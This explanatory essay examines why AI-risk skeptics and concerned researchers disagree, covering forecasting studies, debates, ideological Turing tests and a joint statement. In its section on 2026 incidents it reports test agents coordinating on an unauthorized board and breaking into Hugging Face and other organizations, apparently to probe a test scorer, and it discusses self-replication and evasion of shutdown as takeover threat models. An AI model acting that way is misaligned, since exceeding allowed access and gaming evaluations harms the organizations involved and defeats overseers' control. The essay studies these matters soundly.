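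### What they disagreed about

The skeptics in this project mostly expected AI to become very capable. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The concerned group's median was 88%. A worried researcher who tried to persuade these skeptics that very capable AI is coming would have been arguing against a view most of them did not hold.

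A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period. The researchers then asked about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a collapse in how people rate their lives. The medians were:

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
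| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, so it is unfortunate that "2100 is too soon" was one of the two headings missing from the concerned group's summary. The researchers also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics answering "never".

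The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The few tasks AI could not do might be important, as the last difficult situations have been for self-driving cars. Physical skills might take longer than mental ones. Companies and governments might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic put the chance of this by 2100 at 20.4%, and the median concerned participant put it at 4%.

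Timing explains only part of the disagreement. The median chance given to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 was 1% among skeptics and 32% in the other group. The groups also disagreed about whether an advanced AI would develop goals that make killing people useful. Skeptics generally agreed that such goals were possible, but saw no strong reason to think them more likely than other goals. One skeptic, Gus, gave a 15% chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction, and thought a few fellow skeptics would find that high.

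Teshi, from the concerned group, gave one of the clearest accounts of how the two camps reason. Skeptics list the things that must happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same for survival. In an invented example where each list has five items, and each item has an even chance given the ones before it, the skeptic would put the chance of extinction at 3% and the concerned person would put it at 97%. One person can't consistently accept both lists, but the example shows why someone could follow every step of an opponent's reasoning and still think the opponent had started with the wrong list.

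Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the skeptics, it was that AI would kill a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while for the concerned group, it was that humans would continue to live safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

### Looking for evidence that would move them

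The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

The question that promised to bring the groups closest together was about METR, an organization then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The researchers illustrate its effect with Blake and Yael, who began 22.7 percentage points apart:

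| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | about 19.2 points |

Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find these abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. The researchers combined the two by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which comes to about 22%. The expected gap is then

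0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

or about one point less than at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%, apparently because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and converted the result. Either way, the best question they found would remove very little of the dispute.

The gap between Yael and Blake shrinks only if evaluators do not find the abilities, because Yael would then worry less. If evaluators do find them, Yael would worry much more, but Blake would worry hardly any more than before. The typical skeptic would have responded more than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the discovery only a 1% chance.

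Each group also said it would learn a lot if people it trusted changed their minds. The median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. The median skeptic would not change their estimate. Gus said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so a change in their views wouldn't necessarily be a reason to change his own. The skeptics' most informative question before 2030 was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The study's researchers think participants mostly treated these changes of mind as signs of new evidence rather than simply deferring to their friends, but the study can't separate the two.

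Participants' predictions about their own beliefs may not be reliable. They were asked how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% when they had about ten minutes and 17% when they had about an hour. They also tended to expect new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered them during the project because of political attention to AI. The researchers discarded thirteen conditional forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they contradicted the same person's other answers.

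### What the incidents of 2026 change

In 2023 the skeptics could fairly complain that the case for concern lacked real-life examples. Blake quoted a researcher who admitted that nobody could check arguments about AI risk by observation or mathematics, as people do in most fields. Since then, however, AI agents have broken into real organizations.

METR investigated one case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined the attack. Later that month, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic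 had disclosed that its own models broke into three organizations during misconfigured tests.

The Hugging Face attack bears most directly on instrumental convergence. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. A concerned person can point out that the agents gained unauthorized access to reach a mundane goal, much as the theory predicts. A skeptic can reply that nothing in this suggests a wish to harm people, and that agents in a hacking test were already looking for ways to break in.

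The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident also bears on the skeptics' expectation that people will notice danger in time. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had likely carried out the attack of July 11 to 13, and moved to contain them. People noticed and responded, but OpenAI took about a week to discover its agents' likely role.

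Some of the 2023 questions nearly describe these events. One asked whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AI systems after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which included autonomous hacking. The median skeptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%. Whether the Hugging Face case counts depends on whether agents in a hacking test were acting autonomously and whether containing them amounts to disabling the system.

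The break-ins alone do not settle the question about METR's findings, which requires all three abilities outside a test. Wesley warned in 2023 that his answer depended heavily on what would count as resisting shutdown.

Some skeptics had also said in advance that events like these would not change their minds. James, the only one who thought the three abilities unlikely to be dangerous, argued that a model might barely have them, that it could have them without harming anyone, and that their discovery would lead people to strengthen safeguards. In the data from Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, Eve gave a 15% chance that a cybersecurity breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people by 2030, and would have kept the same 3% estimate of catastrophe if it happened. This 2023 forecast implied that the much less serious break-ins of 2026 would not change Eve's estimate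 either.

The 2023 lists would therefore make a poor answer key for a test held today. A concerned writer posing as a skeptic would sound out of date if they claimed that AI has never overstepped its limits outside a thought experiment. They would be more plausible if they acknowledged the break-ins and argued that stealing access to a company's computers is still very far from killing everyone on Earth.

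## Role reversals, steelman essays and joint statements about AI risk

The forecasters of 2023 were paid, and they had moderators and eight weeks to learn what their opponents thought. Most people who try to state the other side's case on AI risk do it on a podcast or a blog, and they often judge for themselves how well they did.

EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test* defines the test loosely, as whether someone can state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents do. The entry names Caplan as the inventor, but its definition leaves out the impostor hidden among believers and the voters trying to find him, so anyone can claim to have passed.

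### Liron Shapira as Robin Hanson

Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about whether AI will wipe out humanity. In 2024 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued the same subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. Shapira wrote in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* that he puts the chance of doom at about 50% and Hanson puts it below 1%.

To prepare, Shapira played Hanson in a practice debate against David Xu. He also read nearly everything Hanson had written about AI doom and listened to his interviews. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024), Shapira called the role-play an ideological Turing test exercise and admitted that it "wasn't quite enough to fully anticipate the real Robin's answers". Shapira was judging his own performance, though his assessment is more credible because it is unfavorable.

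Shapira's task was also harder than the one in Caplan's test. An impostor in Caplan's chat room only has to sound like a liberal, while Shapira was trying to predict what one particular man would say next.

Shapira repeatedly described Hanson's views during the debate and in his commentary on it, so his descriptions can be compared with Hanson's own words. They should be his best attempts, because he had finished preparing before the debate and had spent hours reviewing the recording for the commentary.

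Shapira got the central disagreement right. He thinks intelligence is a single ability that could increase enormously inside one machine. He wrote that Hanson accepts that capacity can rise well above the human level, but doubts that a general problem-solving ability is the key to it. Hanson had said that there is "enormous headroom in capacity", and had objected when Shapira tried to separate intelligence from everything else that makes the world economy productive.

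Shapira did worse on culture, which Hanson considers humanity's "superpower". According to Shapira, Hanson thinks apes would get exponential economic growth if they could only copy one another better. Hanson had defined culture as the ability to watch others, work out what is worth copying, and copy it successfully. Shapira left out the middle step, which takes some intelligence. Hanson had partly invited the mistake by saying that apes could have done science if they'd had culture.

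On a third point, Shapira asked Hanson whether he had understood him, much as Carl Rogers recommended. Shapira suggested that Hanson's method of extending past trends would miss a huge disruption, and that Hanson expected to be right mostly because huge disruptions are rare. "Am I characterizing you right?" he asked. Hanson replied that history does contain great accelerations, but that people who track the right figures can see them begin, and he expects another one. By Shapira's own account, in Hanson's main scenario the world economy goes from doubling every 15 years to doubling every two months. The two disagree about how much warning people would get.

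In the last example, Shapira guesses at an answer Hanson never gave. Shapira had asked whether it worried him that OpenAI and Anthropic admit that training a model on people's ratings of its answers won't be enough to align a superintelligent one. Hanson said it didn't, because companies always admit to problems with hypothetical future products. Shapira thought that if he had pressed, Hanson would have said that developers will improve the technique in steps. This guess fits Hanson's remark that people usually bring a technology under control by testing real versions of it, but it makes him sound more optimistic than he was. Hanson said he saw no better solution than to wait until advanced AI exists and then look for problems, because he thought people could do very little in advance.

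### When Hanson restated Shapira

Hanson had just as much trouble restating Shapira's view. Shapira described a future model that writes a plan for making a business more money. The owner runs the plan, and the AI pursues the goal in ways the owner never intended and can't stop. Hanson asked whether the main point was that people might get bad advice from AI advisers. Shapira said that this was "not a good characterization", because it suggests that a person slowly considers the advice. Hanson then asked whether the point was that people might authorize bad projects on an AI's advice. Shapira accepted this but called the authorization trivial, since someone only has to press a key.

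At the end, Hanson said the scenario was still unclear to him and wasn't the one he had expected. He wished Shapira had written a short essay he could have read in advance. Shapira answered that people who expect doom see their view as the simple default, so they mostly respond to each skeptic's particular objection. He pointed to AISafety.info, a website that collects such responses. This makes the concerned group's case harder to imitate, because a skeptic has to learn many replies and guess which ones a believer would use.

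One reader of the debate complained that Hanson seemed not to have even skimmed the best-known doom scenarios. That is unlikely, since he had debated Yudkowsky on the subject sixteen years earlier. Hanson kept returning to a world where billions of AIs at similar levels hold each other back, while the scenarios start with one AI far ahead of everyone. He may have known the scenarios well but rejected that starting assumption, and a reader who takes it for granted could mistake the rejection for ignorance.

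Shapira thought the debate had found two cruxes: whether a single mind can become vastly better than humans at achieving goals, and whether economic data will give enough warning. The second is less clearly a crux for Hanson. He said that a jump in the rate at which AI takes over jobs would make him look more closely, but not that he would then expect catastrophe.

Two years later, Shapira claimed to have passed an ideological Turing test. The show notes for his podcast episode *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence”?* (Shapira, 2026) list a segment titled "Liron Passes the Ideological Turing Test". He was debating Steven Balik, an investor who bets against companies, about whether Yudkowsky and other advocates of AI safety were to blame for recent attacks on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A pass would show that Shapira understood an accusation about the concerned group's rhetoric, which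 people can make whatever they think of the risk. The claim is also weak evidence because it comes from Shapira's own podcast.

### A skeptic's list of what doom requires

Skeptics also state the concerned group's case, often as a list of things that would all have to happen. Hanson gave Shapira a list of seven:

1. A weak AI system rapidly improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
2. People fail to monitor and stop it.
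3. It becomes capable in many different fields.
4. It has goals and plans, and acts on them.
5. It doesn't obey its creators or owners.
6. Its values change from those its creators had.
7. No other AI notices and opposes it.

Shapira explained Hanson's estimate of less than 1% by assuming that the seven items are independent and each has an even chance, so the chance of all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%.

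Shapira rejected the list as a known trick. He argued, as Teshi did in the 2023 project, that survival can be broken into a list too. Hanson replied that Shapira would then have to name an underlying cause that makes the seven things happen together. Shapira answered, mostly in his later commentary, that the items make each other more likely. For example, he argued that it would not be very surprising for monitoring to fail if a system had improved by several orders of magnitude and had goals that conflict with ours.

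The chance that all seven premises hold depends heavily on whether each one makes the next more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the first has an even chance and each of the other six has an 80% chance once the ones before it have happened. The chance of all seven is then 0.5 × 0.8⁶, or about 13%. Treating them as seven separate coin tosses gives about 0.78%, so two people can agree on the list of premises and still differ by a factor of seventeen. A skeptic who lists the premises correctly but treats them as separate coin tosses has left out a large part of the argument.

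Two of the items also differ from what Shapira believes. His argument doesn't require the improvement to be very fast. He said even years or decades would be quick enough unless people learn to align AI in time. His argument also doesn't require the AI's values to change, because in his example the plan was never what the owner meant. A skeptic could therefore refute both items without changing his mind.

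It also matters which items someone thinks a new argument affects. If Shapira had convinced Hanson that the first item was certain, and Hanson had treated the rest as independent, Hanson's estimate would have risen only from 0.8% to 1.6%. Shapira would have expected that concession to change nearly everything, so he could easily have concluded that Hanson was refusing to follow the evidence.

### Objections written by people who worry

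In 2019, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher concerned about AI risk, published *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It lists sensible rules of thumb that lead people to dismiss the danger without examining the arguments. For example, the scenario sounds like science fiction, and people who warned about earlier technologies have often been wrong.

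He thinks these rules mislead people in this case, but they are a kinder explanation of skepticism than greed or stupidity, since nobody has time to investigate every alarming claim. The list covers only reasons for not looking into the subject, though, so someone could memorize it without learning why a skeptic like Hanson, who has looked into it for years, still disagrees.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, set out the argument for concern in steps and listed the gaps she saw in each. She suggested that advanced AI may not pursue goals as single-mindedly as the argument assumes, that small differences between an AI's values and ours may not be disastrous, and that human success may owe more to shared knowledge than to individual brains. She also asked whether the same reasoning would prove that corporations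 are about to destroy us.

The doubts in Grace's essay were her own, whereas a steelman normally strengthens someone else's argument. She still considered the risk a reasonable concern, but couldn't see how anyone would conclude that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely. Her essay therefore doesn't test how well she could pose as a skeptic.

Some of her objections match those of a real skeptic, Hanson, who used both the point about shared knowledge and the one about corporations against Shapira. He argued that companies are already superintelligent in an important sense, because they far outclass any individual at designing products and persuading people to buy them. He said people survive among companies because companies compete, and asked why AIs couldn't keep each other in check the same way.

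Shapira replied that companies are only mildly superintelligent, because their human employees limit how smart they can be. The AI he fears could copy itself a billion times, with each copy much better than the best human at everything. Hanson's argument is more persuasive if many AIs improve together, and Shapira's if one pulls far ahead. The skeptic is claiming that rivals will grow along with the threat. A worried person who has learned only that "corporations are superintelligent too" might miss this and think the skeptic has overlooked the difference in scale.

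Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who also work on AI safety, wrote a long point-by-point reply to Grace's essay, defending the case for concern. That exchange can show whether her objections are sound, but finding out whether they are the ones that matter to skeptics would require asking skeptics.

Spoken steelmen, too, often go unchecked by anyone who holds the view. NonZero (2025) recorded a conversation between Shapira and the journalist Robert Wright that included a segment called "Steelmanning AI accelerationism". Accelerationism is the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible. Both speakers worry about where AI is heading, so neither could say as an accelerationist whether the steelman was accurate.

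People worried about AI risk publish on forums such as LessWrong, where readers enjoy long criticisms of views they share. Skeptics more often write for newspapers, journals and their own newsletters, where fewer readers would be interested in the best case for AI doom. The larger number of steelman essays by worried people therefore doesn't show that they are fairer to their opponents.

### A statement that both sides signed

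In 2025, two teams with sharply different expectations of AI wrote down what they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both works came out that April.

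The joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), grew out of a two-day workshop that July at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised that they couldn't. Carlini brought the group together and wrote a first draft from his conversations with them. The others then rewrote it several times, until everyone thought it represented their views.

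This procedure gives the statement an authority that a solo steelman lacks, because people who hold each view approved the description of it. The authors agreed on eleven points and added reservations to many of them. The table lists five of the points. The authors use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

| Both teams agree | Authors of *AI 2027* add | Authors of *AI as Normal Technology* add |
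|---|---|---|
| AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't mean AI can do the job, and people will outperform it in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | They agree "only barely" | They don't expect it any time soon |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Something more important than any earlier technology will follow very quickly | Slow adoption will limit the effects, and people will still have plenty to do |
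| Nobody has solved alignment | A solution is essential, because other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman | Other controls will help to manage the effects |
| A secret, rapid rise in AI's abilities would be dangerous | AI that improves itself could cause one | A lack of real-world data, among other things, could prevent one |

Each team made concessions. The *AI 2027* team accepted that AI will be a normal technology until shortly before strong AGI, with industries adopting it gradually, and that even in 2029 it may not reliably book a flight to Paris. Their median dates for strong AGI had moved from 2028–2031, when they published their scenario, to 2030–2035.

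Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if people build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the world will not be normal at all and their view will have failed. They also agreed that AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect, and that people should not give these systems enough power to cause a catastrophe. A worried reader who thinks that skeptics trust AI would be wrong about at least these two.

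Some of this agreement follows from the definition of strong AGI, which nearly guarantees that its arrival would transform the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that without thinking strong AGI likely. They doubt that anyone can build such a system in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn through use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could improve. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will automate AI research first and then improve much faster. One commenter said the dispute was about whether the main bottleneck lies inside the AI or in the world around it, and asked both teams what evidence in the next two or three years would change their minds. The statement doesn't list such evidence, but the authors said they were working on measurements that would distinguish between their two predicted futures.

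The predictions the two teams share wouldn't require either to change its mind, even if they came true. Both teams thought it possible that AI would master the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people, by 2027 or 2028. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that such scores wouldn't show that AI can replace workers.

Writing the statement didn't require either team to set out the other's case unaided, because in a joint draft each side can correct the other's description of its views. Narayanan and Kapoor think the unaided task is difficult. Their guide to their own essay, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, has the heading "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another".

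### Analysis by outsiders

Researchers outside both camps can sort the arguments without having a position to defend. Fisher and Severini, for example, distinguish how much AI will change society from whether the change will be good. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from conversations about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It traced disagreement about existential risk mainly to different beliefs about complex systems, and found that the speakers' moral values did not differ much. Some speakers expected designers to determine how such a system behaves, while others expected behavior to emerge that nobody had designed.

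This finding is useful to anyone who suspects that opponents don't care about human survival. It also fits part of the debate between Shapira and Hanson, since Shapira fears that an AI will do things its makers never intended. But Hanson's reasons for doubt included competition between AIs, the slow spread of innovations and the history of economic growth. A summary organized around design and emergence could be accurate and still omit what a particular skeptic finds most convincing. The joint statement avoids that problem because the people it describes could strike out anything they didn't recognize as their own view.

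### How a blind version could work

None of these attempts used blind judging, although Shapira's practice debate came close to providing the material for it. An organizer could mix Shapira's answers in the role of Hanson with Hanson's own answers to the same questions, and give judges typed transcripts so that they couldn't recognize the voices. The questions would have to be new, because Hanson has published so much that a judge could look up his opinions.

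Even then, the result would apply only to Hanson, who is an unusual skeptic, and a person who failed to pass as him might do well as a more typical one. The view that AI is a normal technology would be a better subject if the organizer could recruit several people who hold it, because their genuine statements would provide a baseline.

The joint statement could help a judge choose questions for an ideological Turing test. Asking whether alignment is solved would be useless, because both teams say it isn't. The judge would learn more by asking why skeptics think strong AGI can't come out of a laboratory, or why they think a high score on a programming benchmark doesn't mean that AI can replace programmers. An impostor who knows only that skeptics expect slow progress would struggle to answer either question.

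## What a pass or a failure shows about bias

Suppose a researcher worried about AI risk took an ideological Turing test and the judges accepted her as a skeptic. A skeptic who had accused her of not understanding his side should then be less sure of the accusation. How much less depends on how often people who don't understand the skeptics' view also pass.

### How far one result should move an accuser

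All the numbers in this calculation are invented. The skeptic starts at 50% that the researcher doesn't understand his side. People who understand it pass the test 80% of the time, and people who don't understand it pass 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she doesn't understand, given that she passed, is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 38%

That is a small change given the work of recruiting judges and genuine writers. If the test were so hard that only 10% of people who don't understand the view could pass, the same formula would give about 11%. The table also shows the effect of a failure, and a third case in which the judges' camp is so divided that they reject most people who understand the view.

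| Test | Pass rate of people who understand | Pass rate of people who don't | Chance she doesn't understand, after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 50% | 38% | 71% |
| Hard | 80% | 10% | 11% | 82% |
| Hard, with divided judges | 40% | 10% | 20% | 60% |

When the judges are divided, a failure barely supports the accusation of bias, but a pass is still fairly strong evidence against it. Nobody knows which row best describes the published experiments, because none of them included a group of impostors known to be ignorant of the other side.

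### Why a pass can make bias look more likely

If biased and unbiased people pass equally often, a pass is no evidence about bias, and an accuser who thought bias was 50% likely should still think so. Bias need not make passing harder. A lawyer hired to attack a theory, for example, may learn it better than a neutral reader would.

Bias might also stop people from learning the other side's case. Suppose 60% of biased people and 80% of unbiased people understand it. On the hard test in the second row, 52% of biased people and 66% of unbiased people would pass, so a pass would lower the chance of bias from 50% to 44%.

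However, an accuser usually wants to explain why someone disagrees with him, and then the result is less obvious. Suppose he gives a 50% chance that the researcher doesn't understand his case, a 25% chance that she understands it but has a motive for rejecting it, and a 25% chance that she understands it and honestly weighs the evidence differently. If she passes the hard test, these become 11%, 44% and 44%. His estimate of bias rises because the pass makes ignorance much less likely, but his estimate of honest disagreement rises just as much, so he still has no reason to think one more likely than the other. People who say "she knows the argument perfectly well, so she must be lying" overlook the second increase.

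Caplan was more optimistic, calling the ability to pass "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom" at Econlib. His claim holds only if objective people pass more often than others, and the evidence for this is poor. In the experiment by Mastroianni's team, strong partisans were as convincing in the opposing role as weak partisans.

Caplan also thought that passing could be evidence about the view being imitated. He argued that a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be right if learning to explain it leads almost automatically to agreement, as he believed happens with free trade. In the AI debate, each side could use the first part of this rule against the other. Applying the rule also requires counting the people who change their minds. Someone who learns the case for AI risk and accepts it is no longer a skeptic,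 so a study that recruits skeptics, as the 2023 project did, can't show how often learning the case leads to agreement.

### Whether a mimic can pass without understanding

The economist Noah Smith thinks the test is a poor measure of understanding even when people run it properly. He compares passing it to the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Smith argues that an impostor can memorize an ideology's questions and answers because there are only so many of them.

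Smith's example is the Austrian school of economics, some of whose members derive their theory from the axiom that humans act. If a judge asked why anyone must accept this axiom, an impostor could reply that denying it is itself an action and therefore self-contradictory. Smith took this answer from an Austrian institute's website and says it makes no sense to him. He still thinks that if he reworded it a little, an Austrian judge might prefer him to a believer who had memorized less.

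One of his readers answered that the same complaint applies to almost every exam. Another said that mathematics professors get around it by changing a familiar problem until memory isn't enough. A judge could test Smith's impostor in the same way, using an objection from a third reader. A man who answers "No" when asked whether he is awake proves that he is awake now, but not that he never sleeps. Likewise, someone who denies the axiom may be acting at that moment without showing that people always act. The impostor's borrowed paragraph doesn't help him answer this objection, whereas an informed Austrian would at least know the school's usual response.

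The same method would work on AI risk. Someone posing as a worried researcher can easily memorize the claim that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek resources. A judge could ask whether this applies to an AI told to finish one report by Friday and then stop. A person who had only memorized the claim would have to guess, while one who understood the argument might say that the AI could still gain from extra computers, or from preventing anyone from interrupting it before Friday.

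Smith's real-life example is the physicist Alan Sokal, who got a deliberately nonsensical article published in a cultural studies journal. Readers objected that the editors later said they wouldn't have published it if a humanities scholar had written it. The editors also said they had liked the idea of a physicist taking their side. If so, Sokal passed as a useful outsider rather than as one of their own. The editors had a reputation to protect, but one reader believed them because the excuse didn't make them look any better.

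Smith thought intelligence, which he took the original Turing test to measure, was much harder to fake than ideology. That contrast is less convincing now. As *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) recounts, the interrogators in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* took GPT-4.5 for a human more often than they did the real human participants when the model was told to adopt a suitable persona. People can accept that result and still disagree about whether the model understands anything. They could have the same disagreement about an impostor who passes an ideological Turing test and then claims, as Smith imagines, not to have understood a word. If we define understanding as the ability to pass, the impostor is mistaken. Otherwise we need another standard, such as how he handles questions he couldn't have prepared for.

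Smith also objects that most people who invoke the ideological Turing test never run one. They say "I bet you couldn't pass an ideological Turing test", which he hears as a way of calling an opponent stupid, or of making him argue in someone else's vocabulary and from someone else's premises. He is right about the taunt, which is another untested accusation. But he doesn't object to people trying to understand their opponents because they want to be able to pass.

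### What understanding an opponent requires

In *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*, the philosopher Michael Hannon sets a higher standard than reciting someone's reasons. On his account, you understand someone when you can take up their perspective and see what makes their goal good from there. To understand why a man called Harris voted for Donald Trump, you have to find what Harris thought was desirable about it. One way to do this, Hannon says, is to temporarily set aside your own beliefs and desires and reason from the other person's. You don't have to agree with Harris afterwards, and his beliefs don't have to be true.

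Hannon uses Caplan's test, which he renames the political Turing test, as a rough check on whether someone has managed this. A Democrat who says that Republicans voted for Trump "because they are stupid" would fail. Hannon grants that the test is "not a perfect criterion", and on his own account it can't be, because an impostor might pass by listing every reason a skeptic gives for letting AI companies carry on, without seeing why a decent person would find those reasons sufficient.

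The standard of empathic understanding may be hardest to meet when people need it most. Scudder (2014) objects that people often can't achieve such understanding of those who are most different from them. Hannon accepts that this is sometimes impossible, but warns that when we can't make sense of a view, we tend to assume it makes no sense, though the problem may be our own lack of imagination.

He also worries that it is hard to imagine a view from the inside without coming to see it as somewhat appropriate. Believers could turn this into an argument nobody can refute by saying that anyone who really understood the danger of AI would feel it, so a calm skeptic can't have understood. Blind judging blocks this argument because the judges have to decide before they learn that the writer is a skeptic.

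Hannon's discussion of motives is the part most relevant to bias accusations. He accepts a point from another philosopher, Hilary Kornblith, that people sometimes don't know why they hold their views, and rationalize while believing they are giving their reasons. If researchers worried about AI risk were doing this, a skeptic who repeated their stated reasons exactly would pass the test, but neither he nor the judges would have learned what caused their worry. An ideological Turing test compares what people say, so a motive that believers hide from themselves doesn't affect the score.

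Kornblith adds that motives needn't always be hard to discover. If one source of distortion were very common, as Marxists say class interest is, you could identify it without knowing much about any individual. Andreessen's charge that chief executives want regulation to shut out competitors is a claim of this type. To check it, you would have to compare people who stand to profit with equally informed people who don't. Accusers should also distrust their first guess about motives, since Hannon cites research finding that people attribute relatively negative motives to those who disagree with them.

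### Advantages that have nothing to do with fairness

People who used to hold a position pass easily when they have to argue for it. One commenter at Econlib, a socialist before becoming a libertarian, expected no trouble stating the socialist case, but perhaps some trouble making it convincing. Another replied that almost every libertarian had to be argued out of some earlier position. A camp with many converts could therefore do better on the test than its opponents without being more open-minded.

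Most people in the concerned group were presumably once unworried about AI, but this probably helps them less than having been a socialist helps the ex-socialist. Someone who has never thought about a danger doesn't have a skeptic's reasons for discounting it.

People can also present a view convincingly without ever having held it. A third commenter mentioned Ken MacLeod, a Trotskyist novelist whose libertarian characters argue so well that a libertarian society has given two of his books its annual award.

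How well someone does on the test also depends on how much has been written about the opposing view and whether universities teach it, as Caplan pointed out about Keynesian economics. Long essays and websites explain the case for worrying about AI, whereas the skeptics' case is more scattered. A worried researcher who fails may therefore have had less to study from than a skeptic who fails.

Some views take less study to imitate than others. One of Smith's readers said that a UFO enthusiast could easily pose as a skeptic by saying there has never been any good evidence, but a skeptic posing as an enthusiast would have to learn many particular stories. A test on AI risk could be lopsided in the same way if the judges accepted "there's no evidence" as a full statement of skepticism. To avoid this, they would need to ask why people who expect AI to become extremely capable still doubt that it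 will kill everyone.

Some people fail the test because they decided the other side wasn't worth their time. One commenter at Econlib defended this by saying that if someone shows you a proof that one equals five, you don't need to find the step where he divided by zero. Another replied that he had dismissed conservatives and libertarians for that reason when he was a committed liberal, and changed his views only after he stopped. Nobody can study every strange claim, but a person who skips one can't tell whether he has saved time or missed something. Failing the test shows that he doesn't know the other side's case, but not whether he had a good reason not to learn it.

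Hannon expects the most politically active citizens to be the least likely to pass, because the political scientist Diana Mutz found that they seldom talk to people who disagree and are worse at explaining opposing views. He infers this from her surveys, not from an actual test, and the results for strong partisans in Mastroianni's experiment don't support it. If he is right, campaigners on both sides of the AI debate would understand each other less well than their camps do as a whole.

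### What the 2023 project leaves unexplained

The 22 forecasters from 2023 summarized each other's main arguments fairly well and then barely changed their forecasts. This weakens the charge that "they don't know our arguments", at least for this group, though the summaries were closer to the easy test in the table than to the hard one. In light of this result, Rosenberg and colleagues ask how far beliefs come from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from motives unrelated to evidence.

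Motive is the hardest of these to assess. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considered whether superforecasters might give low estimates of extinction risk because nobody can collect a prize after humanity has died out, and whether experts might unconsciously protect their reputations. The organizers of the 2022 tournament tried to limit the first problem by paying mostly for other things, such as persuasive arguments and correct predictions of other people's forecasts. This removes one financial reason for giving a low estimate but doesn't address any concern about reputation.

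The skeptics' comments also fit badly with the idea that they wanted an excuse to ignore the risk. Several described their own forecasts as worryingly high. One wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as to a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". Such comments are easy to make, but they are odd for someone who wants to keep regulators away.

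The evidence for group loyalty is more direct. One participant in the 2022 tournament, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, suspected that strong team identities had contributed to "tribal stubbornness" on both sides. Another's explanation was that people rarely change their minds in comment threads, where replies arrive days apart. The 2023 project added video calls and moderators, but the forecasts still moved little, so the comment threads are a less likely explanation.

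In the 2023 project, both groups said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind would suggest new evidence, but they couldn't rule out that the forecasters would be deferring to people whose approval they value.

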